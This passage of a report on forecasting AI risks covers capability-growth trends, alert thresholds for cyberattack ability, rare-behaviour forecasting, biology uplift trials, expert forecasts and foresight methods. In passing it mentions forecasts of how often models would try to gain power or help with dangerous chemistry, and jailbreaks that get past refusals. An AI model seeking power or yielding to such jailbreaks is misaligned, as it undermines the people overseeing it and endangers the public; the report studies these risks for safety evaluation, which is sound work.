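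For models released in the year before the July study, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, the doubling time was 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. Even with the original 2.5-million-token cap, these models were improving considerably faster than the estimated doubling time of 4.7 months. But a year of releases provides few data points, and such a fast rate could easily be temporary.

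A test meant to warn of attacks should use the budget an attacker would be willing to pay for, which buys more tokens as prices fall. How much a limited budget distorts the results also depends on the field. Extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an attack to see whether it succeeds. On HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

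### Setting the alert early enough

A growth rate shows how far below the capability threshold an alert has to be. Suppose ability doubles every d months, testers run a new round every D months, and safeguards take S months to build. In the worst case, a model scores just under the alert threshold A on the day of a test. Ability grows for D months before the next test reveals that models have passed the alert, and for another S months while the developer builds the safeguards. By then ability has reached A × 2^((D+S)/d). If that must not exceed the capability threshold C, then

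A ≤ C / 2^((D+S)/d).

This has the same form as Google DeepMind's safety buffer, except that ability grows by multiplication and the buffer also covers the time needed to build safeguards.

Suppose the capability threshold is a horizon of 8 hours, tests are three months apart and safeguards take three months to build. To give six months of warning, the alert has to be set at about 4.8 hours if the horizon doubles every 8 months, or 3.3 hours if it doubles every 4.7 months. If a developer assumes the slower rate but the faster one occurs, the alert level is reached only about 3.5 months before the threshold. Up to three of those months may pass before the next test, leaving as little as two weeks to build the safeguards.

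The table applies the same calculation to the newer estimates.

| Estimated doubling time | Where the alert belongs | Warning from an alert at 4.8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (November 2025) | 4.8 hours | 6 months |
| 4.7 months (February 2026) | 3.3 hours | 3.5 months |
| 67–91 days (models of the past year, 2.5 million tokens) | 1.2–2.0 hours | 1.7–2.2 months |
| 40–50 days (the same period, 50 million tokens) | 20–38 minutes | 1.0–1.2 months |

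An alert at 20 minutes is close to useless, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost reached that level even under the low cap. When growth is this fast, the developer should either start building safeguards immediately or test more often and build them faster. For example, testing monthly instead of quarterly would raise the alert level for a 4.7-month doubling time from 3.3 hours to 4.4 hours.

The alert, the capability threshold and the tests must all use the same token budget. In July 2026, the best models had a horizon of about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens, below the 3.3-hour alert. At 50 million tokens, their horizon was 14 hours, well past the 8-hour capability threshold. A developer could therefore find either no cause for alarm or a serious breach in the same models, depending on the token budget.

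The interval between tests is also less predictable than the formula suggests. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may measure some models late and skip others because its capacity is limited. A model can also improve between releases. After the institute published its first results on Mythos Preview, it received a newer version, which was the first model to complete the "Cooling Tower" range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

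Network defenders may have some extra time after the first model crosses a threshold if its developer keeps it behind safeguards, because attackers without access must wait for a comparable model that they can download and modify. According to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, recent downloadable models performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so this second warning period is also getting shorter.

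### When ability seems to jump

The lead-time rule assumes smooth growth, but the AI Security Institute's results on its hardest range, Zero Energy, looked abrupt. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every attempt. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately include a way in. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reported that the institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

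Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) qualifies this result by noting that the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the simulated network, and a set-up mistake gave the model a head start. But GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, a price that would deter few criminals.

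A jump in complete successes can come from steady improvement at individual steps. If a model had to succeed at all 32 steps of The Last Ones, independently and with no retries, 90% reliability per step would give it about a 3% chance of completing the attack, and 99% would give it about a 72% chance. The institute records how many steps each model completes, so it can project that number as well as the number of complete attacks.

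Some jumps have other causes, such as a new training method, and even a good measure of partial progress might give little warning of them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also notes that few of the field's forecasts have come due, so it is hard to say how often forecasters' methods are right. It recommends combining several imperfect signals and watching for breaks in a trend as well as extending it.

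### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Every test is too hard for some models and too easy for others, so combining tests of different difficulty gives a longer trend. The research group Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it keeps up to date. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

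One method applies a version of the formula from educational testing to whole benchmarks. A model's score is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the steepness of the curve. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. The method can compare two models that never took the same test if other models link their tests. For instance, if one model took an easy test and another took a hard one, a third model that took both shows how far apart the tests are in difficulty.

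On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If that trend continues, the best model would score about 4.4 in October 2028, up from 2.65 for GPT-5. The researchers also tested the method on past data. A forecast made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low for the following year, because reasoning models arrived just after that date. The researchers chose the date as close to the worst case, so the small error is encouraging.

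The index may be more useful for noticing that a trend has changed. In simulations with a moderate amount of noise, the method detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months when all models sped up together. But it raised false alarms in an average of 38% of simulations in which nothing had changed. If one period in five contained a real acceleration and the method caught every one, only about 40% of its alarms would be correct. That is enough to justify a closer look but not an expensive safeguard.

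Applied to real scores, the method finds a break in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This 1.95-fold acceleration is just short of the twofold increase the researchers had set as their test. Even successful detection takes time. In the earlier example, a developer with 3.5 months of warning could lose most of it waiting for the index to confirm the acceleration.

The index predicts general ability better than any particular dangerous skill. Claude models did better than it predicted on one coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. A model with a sudden improvement in hacking alone could barely raise the index. Warning of such a jump still requires hacking tests, and the index can help check whether general progress has changed pace.

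### Predicting a model from smaller or unfinished training runs

Time horizons and the index extend trends across existing models. A developer can also estimate how a particular model will perform before it finishes training, by training smaller models the same way and measuring how performance changes with the amount of computing.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) describes how researchers predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute. They used the formula L(F) = aF^b + c, where F is the training compute, b is negative and c is the loss that no amount of compute removes. They also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute.

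A model's loss is easier to predict than the abilities that safety tests measure. On one reasoning task, earlier models had done worse as they grew larger, so extending the trend would have predicted a low score for GPT-4, but it scored high. A dangerous ability that small models lack altogether is even harder to predict, because their scores are all zero and show no trend to extend.

Ho and colleagues applied a similar idea to their single scale of capability. They assume that capability within a family of models trained by one recipe is C = k ln F + b, where b now stands for the quality of the training method. They had enough data on three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and their estimates of k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20. Ten times as much training compute would therefore add about 0.28 to 0.46 units, or roughly six to ten months of progress at the usual rate.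 This range is wide for a planning estimate, and it comes from fitting the equation to finished models, not from predicting results in advance.

A change in the training method undermines projections from smaller training runs, because those runs used the old method. Such changes are common. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year, though their uncertainty range extends from no improvement to fiftyfold. A developer who adopts a new technique has to repeat the small runs with it, and even then may miss an effect that appears only in large models.

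Testing a model partway through its training avoids some of these problems. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman et al., 2023) examined how to predict which passages a model would memorise word for word, a risk when the training data include private information. Partly trained versions of the model predicted this better than fully trained smaller models. Testing during training also lets the developer stop, change the data or prepare safeguards before the full ability appears.

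Some transitions during training are abrupt, and researchers are looking for signs of them inside the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work, including the search for internal measures that change before behaviour does. In small networks learning simple arithmetic, researchers have found gradual internal changes behind an apparently sudden improvement. However, they could choose what to measure because they already knew which ability would emerge, which a developer watching for an unknown danger would not know.

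### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

A model can also become more dangerous without becoming more capable, simply because more people use it. If it gives a harmful answer once in every million queries, a test with 10,000 queries has a 99% chance of missing the problem. At 100 million queries a day, the model would give about 100 harmful answers daily.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate this risk before release. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model would produce the harmful behaviour, even if it didn't do so in the test. When the behaviour is a specific piece of text, they can multiply the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token, which gives the probability of outputs far too rare to see by sampling.

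They then look at the queries with the highest probabilities. As the number of queries n grows, the most dangerous query in the set tends to become more dangerous. The researchers found that if pₙ is the highest probability among n queries, −ln pₙ shrinks approximately as a power of n. A plot of −ln(−ln pₙ) against ln n is therefore close to a straight line, which they can extend to the number of queries expected after release.

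Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst of 1,000 test queries has a probability p of one in a million of producing instructions for a dangerous chemical. If −ln p halves along the fitted line with every thousandfold increase in queries, the worst of a million queries would have a one-in-a-thousand chance. Anyone who found that query and repeated it a few thousand times would probably get the instructions.

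The forecasts held up for up to a thousand times as many queries as were used to make them. They included predictions of how often a model would help with dangerous chemistry or try to gain power. The method is therefore useful for deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards before a company moves it from a small trial to general release.

The forecast applies only to the model tested and to queries like those in the test. An update to the model can change every probability at once. So can a new jailbreak, which is wording that gets past a model's refusals, because thousands of people may start sending queries unlike any in the sample once someone posts it online. A developer can include known jailbreaks in the test and repeat the forecast after each update, but has to rely on monitoring after release to catch jailbreaks invented later.

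## Human trials and expert forecasts of harm

Instructions for making a dangerous chemical can cause harm only if someone is able to follow them. Capability tests and trend projections measure what a model can produce, but not how much more harm people could do with it. To find out, researchers run trials in which volunteers work with or without AI. They also ask experts how likely a harm would become if a model reached a given score.

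### How an uplift trial works

Researchers measure uplift, the extra help that people get from AI, by randomly assigning volunteers to work with or without it and comparing the results. They assign people at random because those who choose to use AI may be more skilled or more motivated than those who don't. The group without AI can still use search engines and videos, since a criminal would have those anyway.

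*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift as the ratio of people's performance with AI to their performance without it, U = H_AI / H. If 10% of people manage a task unaided and 30% manage it with AI, U is 3. If nobody manages it unaided but some do with AI, U is infinite, which the researchers treat as a sign that the system needs the closest scrutiny. But the ratio doesn't show how many people have become dangerous. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% and a rise from 10% to 50% both give a U of 5, but the larger rise adds a hundred times as many capable people.

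Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to test the AI on its own. If the AI alone does as well as people using it, the users add nothing. If the AI alone does better, the users waste some of its ability.

Like capability tests, these trials use safe proxy tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues would check that a proxy predicts performance on similar safe tasks before relying on it. They suggest that it should explain at least a quarter of the variation in results not used to fit the prediction. This standard is modest, and it doesn't test whether performance on safe tasks predicts performance on the dangerous one.

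### Why a high score may not help a novice

The largest trial in a physical biology laboratory found little benefit from AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, for which the nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 77 people in one group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 had only the internet. All participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

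Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers planned the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the observed success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

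Other results suggest a modest benefit. On the core task that most people completed, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. When the researchers broke the work into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also pooled the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Still, it makes a very large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely.

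Many of the same models helped much more on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices hard biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices using AI were about four times as accurate as those without it (95% range 2.6 to 6.9). They also outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four problem sets with expert results. The study was less rigorous than the laboratory trial. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed rather than random order, and some participants already had experience writing prompts. But these weaknesses probably don't explain a fourfold difference.

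The contrast probably arises because the expert who writes a test question has already identified the problem and described it in technical terms, so the model only has to answer. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it and recognise a bad answer. Even at a computer, models working alone often outscored the novices using them, so the novices were missing some of what the models could offer.

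Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by watching and doing. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it helped.

Tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reported in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND had reanalysed the trial's transcripts. The mid-2025 models had frequently given incorrect advice, and 2026 models were more accurate. This makes the trial less reassuring about current models. If novices failed partly because the advice was wrong, and not only because they lacked hands-on practice, better models could help them more, though only a new trial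 can show by how much.

### Predicting uplift from cheaper tests

By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, the models they had tested were at least six months old. Vaccaro and colleagues propose to shorten the wait by predicting uplift from benchmark scores:

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ.

Each B is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is how much uplift changes when that score rises by one point. Researchers would estimate the βs from past trials, then use a new model's scores to predict its uplift. For example, if β for a troubleshooting test were 0.05, a model that scored 20 points higher would have a predicted uplift one unit higher. Researchers would run new human trials only as spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift passes a level set in advance.

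This would be much faster than a trial for every model, but there is little data to build it on. A formula with five benchmarks needs results from more than five different models, and preferably from many more. Each kind of task would also need its own formula and its own set of trials. In the biology studies, Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues tested many of the same models, with the same benchmark scores, yet found uplift of about 4.2 on a computer and 1.4 in a laboratory. Once models score close to 100% on a benchmark, the prediction stops rising even if real uplift keeps rising.

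The spot checks are therefore essential, and researchers should choose some of them at random. If they ran trials only when the formula predicted high uplift, they would never test the cases where it wrongly predicted low uplift.

Vaccaro and colleagues also want larger trials than usual, because missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would cause concern, and give fivefold uplift as an example. When a trial finds no significant difference, they want researchers to show that any effect is below such a limit. The Active Site trial does better by this standard than one might expect from its low success rates, because the top of its range for uplift, 2.6, is well below five.

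### From uplift to the chance of an epidemic

The probability of an attack also depends on how many people would try and whether anyone would stop them, so even a precise uplift figure isn't enough to estimate it. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates these quantities separately and multiplies them. The calculation starts with the number of people worldwide at various levels of training. It then accounts for the share who could make a virus, the share whom the authorities would catch or stop, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attempt would cause an epidemic. An uplift trial mainly helps estimate the share who could make a virus.

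Righetti considers AI that lets an extra 10% of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps with planning an attack. He estimates that this would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. Eleven reviewers gave similar median figures of 0.1% and 0.6%. Righetti's 90% ranges run from 0.02% to 1.4% without such AI and from 0.15% to 13% with it. These ranges are wide and overlap because little is known about some of the quantities in the estimate, but a critic who thinks the result is wrong can identify which quantity to dispute.

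The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, asked experts directly for the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. Its *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) summarises the answers of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters. The institute also asked how their answers would change if AI reached various capabilities by early 2026. These second answers are conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event assuming that another has happened.

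One condition was that AI would match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, expert virologists with internet access average only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

The median expert put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team of virologists. Most participants expected that to happen only after 2030. But when the institute and SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3, they found that it had already reached that level by April 2025.

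The experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk, but the institute asked about safeguards in a different scenario from the one behind the 1.5% estimate. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if developers protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar materials to screen customers and orders. A large reduction in the 1.5% risk seems plausible too, but the institute didn't ask the experts to estimate it.

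### What a conditional forecast adds to a score

The conditional forecast links a virology test result to a defined harm, which helps officials because they can't tell from a score alone, such as o3's 43.8%, whether to pass a new law or do nothing. A rise from 0.3% to 1.5% in the chance of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. In the influenza scenario, the safeguards would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year. Officials can compare these figures with the cost of the safeguards and decide in advance what to do if a model reaches the score in the forecast.

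Some of the increase from 0.3% to 1.5% may have nothing to do with AI's skill in virology, because a conditional forecast doesn't isolate the effect of its condition. An expert who imagines AI matching top virologists by early 2026 may also imagine that AI has advanced faster in every other field, and raise the estimate for that reason.

A forecaster's estimates should also fit together. If E is the epidemic and C is AI reaching the test result, then

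P(E) = P(E | C) × P(C) + P(E | not C) × (1 − P(C)).

If someone gives 0.3% for P(E) and 1.5% for P(E | C), their P(C) can be at most 20%, because 1.5% × 20% is already the full 0.3%. Once C has happened, they should raise their estimate of P(E) to 1.5%, unless other evidence has also changed the estimate.

A later survey gives reason to doubt that experts reacted this strongly. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the institute questioned 77 people after o3 had already reached the virology result. Their median estimate for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the panel was different and the question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. But it suggests that the 1.5% estimate partly reflected how alarming the test result seemed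 while it was still hypothetical.

### Forecasters and the laboratory trial

A forecast of a 1.5% risk is almost impossible to check against events, because an epidemic is unlikely whether the true risk is 0.3% or 1.5%. The institute therefore also asked the 77 people to predict the result of the Active Site trial. Thirty of them were superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions.

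| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the largest errors even though they knew the work best, perhaps because experts forget how hard their skills were to learn. There were only 17 virologists, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

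Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked about a more worrying result, in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it. The median estimate for that case was 0.7%. The forecasters thus thought that a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would roughly double the risk of an outbreak, and policymakers need estimates of this kind to interpret a trial.

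They expected slow progress. Their median forecast was that 7% of AI users would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The evidence that 2026 models give better advice suggests these figures may be too low.

### Comparing risks with an expert panel

A government might want to prevent many harms besides epidemics. To compare many of them, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer the same questions several times and see the group's anonymous answers in between. In September 2025 the experts gave ratings and reasons. In October and November they saw the others' ratings and reasons and could revise their own ratings. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and reading other people's reasons can clear up misunderstandings.

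For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that might occur within five years, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses). On a severity scale of 1 to 5, the highest averages were too close for their order to mean much. They were 3.49 for dangerous AI capabilities, for competition between developers or states, and for weapons and cyberattacks, 3.47 for concentration of power, and 3.44 for false information.

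The probabilities of catastrophe varied more. The average expert gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, and false information a 12.8% chance, if organisations and governments added no new safeguards against AI risks. With practical, affordable safeguards, the estimate for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, but all 24 risks stayed above 5%.

These percentages are far higher than those in the epidemic study. A yearly risk of 1.5% adds up to about 7% over five years, while the Delphi panel gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe. Part of the difference comes from the Delphi study's definition of catastrophe, which would include a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody. The choice of experts probably matters too. Panel members rated only the risks they specialised in, and people may specialise in a risk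 because it worries them. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

The panel was also narrow. Its members came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Members needed at least two years in a relevant AI job or three substantial research contributions, which usually ruled out hospital emergency planners, though officials at government AI agencies could take part. The panel judged AI users and the public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, but being especially exposed to those risks did not qualify anyone to join. The study is therefore a useful guide to what AI specialists worry about most, but weak evidence of how likely each catastrophe is or how it would affect people in cities such as Lagos or Dhaka.

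### How accurate forecasts of AI progress have been

Most forecasters have expected AI to improve more slowly than it has. In a contest from 2021 to 2023, both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on a set of mathematics problems, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The superforecasters made larger errors than the experts, while the crowd on the public forecasting site Metaculus was among the best calibrated.

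A bigger tournament in 2022 gave a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 participants on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* explains that participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all.

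Most forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress into 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did so to a lesser extent. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they predicted within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

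Some forecasts have predicted much faster progress than occurred. The scenario *AI 2027* described a rapid advance to AI far beyond human ability. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and they revised that figure to about 75% in July 2026. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasters in a 2025 survey were about right on benchmarks but underestimated AI companies' revenue growth.

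Forecasters have tended to underestimate how fast benchmark scores will rise, but in the one large laboratory trial they overestimated how much AI would help novices. An estimate of harm depends on both forecasts, so the errors may partly cancel out, but not reliably. Superforecasters were the most accurate group on the laboratory trial and the least accurate on AI progress, possibly because they expect little change, which improves accuracy only when little changes. A regulator could reasonably ask AI specialists to forecast when a model will reach a given score and superforecasters to forecast what would follow.

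AI systems may soon take over some of this forecasting. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. It is not yet known whether they can do the same on conditional questions, which are hard to score. If the condition never occurs, there is no result to compare with the forecast. If it does occur, a rare harm will probably not follow, whether the forecast was good or bad. Human and AI forecasters can still build a record on questions that will be answered within a year or two, such as how many novices will succeed in the next laboratory trial.

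## Asking people to foresee harms

Laboratory trials, conditional forecasts and capability tests all begin with a harm that someone has already named, such as an epidemic. The SaferAI assessment found that most AI companies commit to very little searching for harms beyond the familiar ones. Foresight methods, which are structured ways of getting people to describe possible futures, can identify harms that no test yet measures. A group can list dozens of possible harms in an afternoon, before anyone has built the product, but finding out which of them deserve a test takes much longer.

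### Writing scenarios

A scenario is a short account of a possible future that starts from present events and trends. It is meant to help people prepare for that future, not to predict it. Military, government and business planners have used scenarios since the 1950s, but few computing researchers used them until recently. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) reviewed 59 papers that used the method in *Scenarios in Computing Research*. Researchers published about two of these papers a year from 2015 to 2020, and 15 in 2024. Some wanted to anticipate threats, while others wanted to learn what people need from a technology or to help marginalised groups imagine its future.

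For *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), people with different roles in relation to generative AI wrote scenarios about its effects on the news. They also suggested remedies, such as allowing only vetted staff to use the technology or creating an oversight body with members from several stakeholder groups. Some answers differed by the writer's role.

A story gives a tester more to work with than a label such as "misinformation". Suppose someone writes a story in which a local reporter uses AI to summarise a court hearing, and the resulting article names a witness as the defendant. A tester can have the AI summarise a few hundred court transcripts and count how often it confuses the people involved.

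Lay people can also suggest ways to prevent harms. For *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025), participants read scenarios about generative AI in the news and named an action that would reduce the harm and who should take it. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) treated such pairs as laws, including one that required news publishers to provide tools for identifying AI-generated articles. A language model then rewrote the scenarios as if the laws were in force.

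### Judging a rule by rewriting the story

In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write stories about 50 kinds of harm, which two of the researchers and a colleague had earlier found in people's own scenarios about AI and the news. For each kind, GPT-4 wrote three stories set in 2029. It then rewrote each one as though the United States had adopted Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which sets transparency obligations for certain AI systems. The researchers asked 234 people in the United States to rate the original and rewritten stories.

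Two of the researchers checked that the stories showed the intended harm and discarded 11 of the 50 kinds, which left 117 pairs of stories. Six people rated each pair, and half of them read the rewritten version first. On a scale of 1 to 5, average severity fell from 3.66 to 3.28. It fell by 0.63 for harms to people's work and by 0.56 for political harms, but didn't change significantly for harms to security and social cohesion. This pattern is believable, because a label lets readers know that AI wrote an article, which wouldn't prevent hacking.

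However, GPT-4 wrote the effects of the labelling rule into the stories that people rated. In one story, an AI-generated scandal drives a candidate out of an election. In the rewritten version, the article carries a label and readers all pay attention to a fact-check. Real readers might ignore both. The raters judged the second version less severe because of this invented outcome, so their ratings are weak evidence that labels work. To test whether labels work, researchers would have to show people labelled and unlabelled articles and measure what they believed afterwards.

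The method is more informative when a rule fails. If a model is told to apply the rule and still can't write a story in which the rule helps much, lawmakers have a hint that they need a different rule for that harm, and the hint takes little effort to get.

### Following effects outward

Most scenarios follow one person through one chain of events, but the Futures Wheel is a group exercise that follows several chains from the same starting point. Participants write a development in the middle of a sheet of paper and its direct effects in a ring around it. They then ask what each effect would lead to, write these second-order effects in another ring, and usually stop after a third. If companion chatbots became common among teenagers, for example, some might confide in a chatbot instead of their friends. Their friends would then get less practice at helping each other, and school counsellors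 might hear about serious problems later because no friend had reported them.

The outer rings contain effects that people rarely think of unprompted, but each extra step makes the whole chain less likely. If each of three steps has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all three happen is 12.5%. Counsellors could also hear about problems later for other reasons, so the probability of that final effect is at least 12.5%.

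In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) asked 42 experts, 42 lay people and a set of AI agents to foresee the risks of four products: companion chatbots, AI toys, "griefbots" that imitate someone who has died, and an imagined app for arranging one's own death. A separate group of 290 specialists rated the results. The agents found many more systemic risks (those that spread widely through society) than the people did. For one product, only 24% of the risks that people named were systemic. But the researchers had filtered the agents' ideas to keep the systemic ones before the specialists rated them, which probably explains part of the gap.

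Whether AI help improves the exercise seems to depend on the system being assessed. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, compared teams with and without AI help in ten workshops with 54 participants. Some teams used the Futures Wheel, and others used empathy mapping, in which a team describes what a person affected by the system sees, hears, says, does, thinks and feels. AI help improved the assessments of a companion chatbot but not those of a system for allocating donated kidneys, where good ideas depend on specialist knowledge.

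In these workshops, a team added a direct effect to the Futures Wheel only if everyone found it plausible. The rule keeps out silly ideas, but it can also exclude a correct one that only one person has the experience to recognise.

### Filling in a grid

A group that brainstorms without a structure can forget whole categories of people. An ethical matrix prevents this by listing the people a system affects in rows and its possible failures in columns, so that someone has to consider every combination. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) turns each cell into an unfinished story. In one, readers imagine that an AI system has wrongly judged them unqualified for a job they applied for, and they explain how this might cause harm.

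Researchers tried the method on five uses of AI: hiring, loans, medical diagnosis and two kinds of message monitoring. Ninety-eight online workers and OpenAI's GPT-3 produced 4,113 answers, of which only 7% were nonsense or not harms. For medical diagnosis, the workers named an average of 8.2 kinds of harm per affected group, GPT-3 named 7.7, and the two together named 11.0. The combined set contained twice as many answers, so adding more workers might also have increased the variety. But across the five uses, the workers tended to write more about stereotyping and damage to reputations, while GPT-3 wrote more about lost opportunities and poor service.

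The method's main practical problem is that its thoroughness creates a lot of reading. A grid of 12 groups and 16 failures has 192 cells, and someone has to read several answers for each. Nine professionals who reviewed the results found harms they thought they would have missed, but they warned that the tool replaces the work of thinking up harms with the demanding work of reviewing them.

*ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2026) uses a similar grid to trace harms to their origins. The columns are biases that enter at different stages of building and using a system. Representation bias comes from training data that leave some groups out. Measurement bias comes from using a poor substitute for the thing of interest, such as past medical spending for medical need. Deployment bias arises when people use a system in a way its designers didn't intend, such as letting it make decisions when it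 was only meant to advise. The rows separate people who build or run the system from those who live with its decisions.

For each combination, people and a language model read a short story and choose the harms they would expect from a standard list. One matrix records their choices, and another shows which links between biases and harms have statistical support. When Tantalaki and colleagues applied this to medical diagnosis and hiring, the expected harms varied with the setting and the person's role. These matrices can help a developer choose a remedy. The developer needs better data if patients would suffer because the data omit people like them, but better data won't be enough if doctors would follow the system uncritically. The links are still only expectations, because a statistical test can show that participants agree that a bias causes a harm, but not that they are right.

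### Prompts from past incidents and simulated stakeholders

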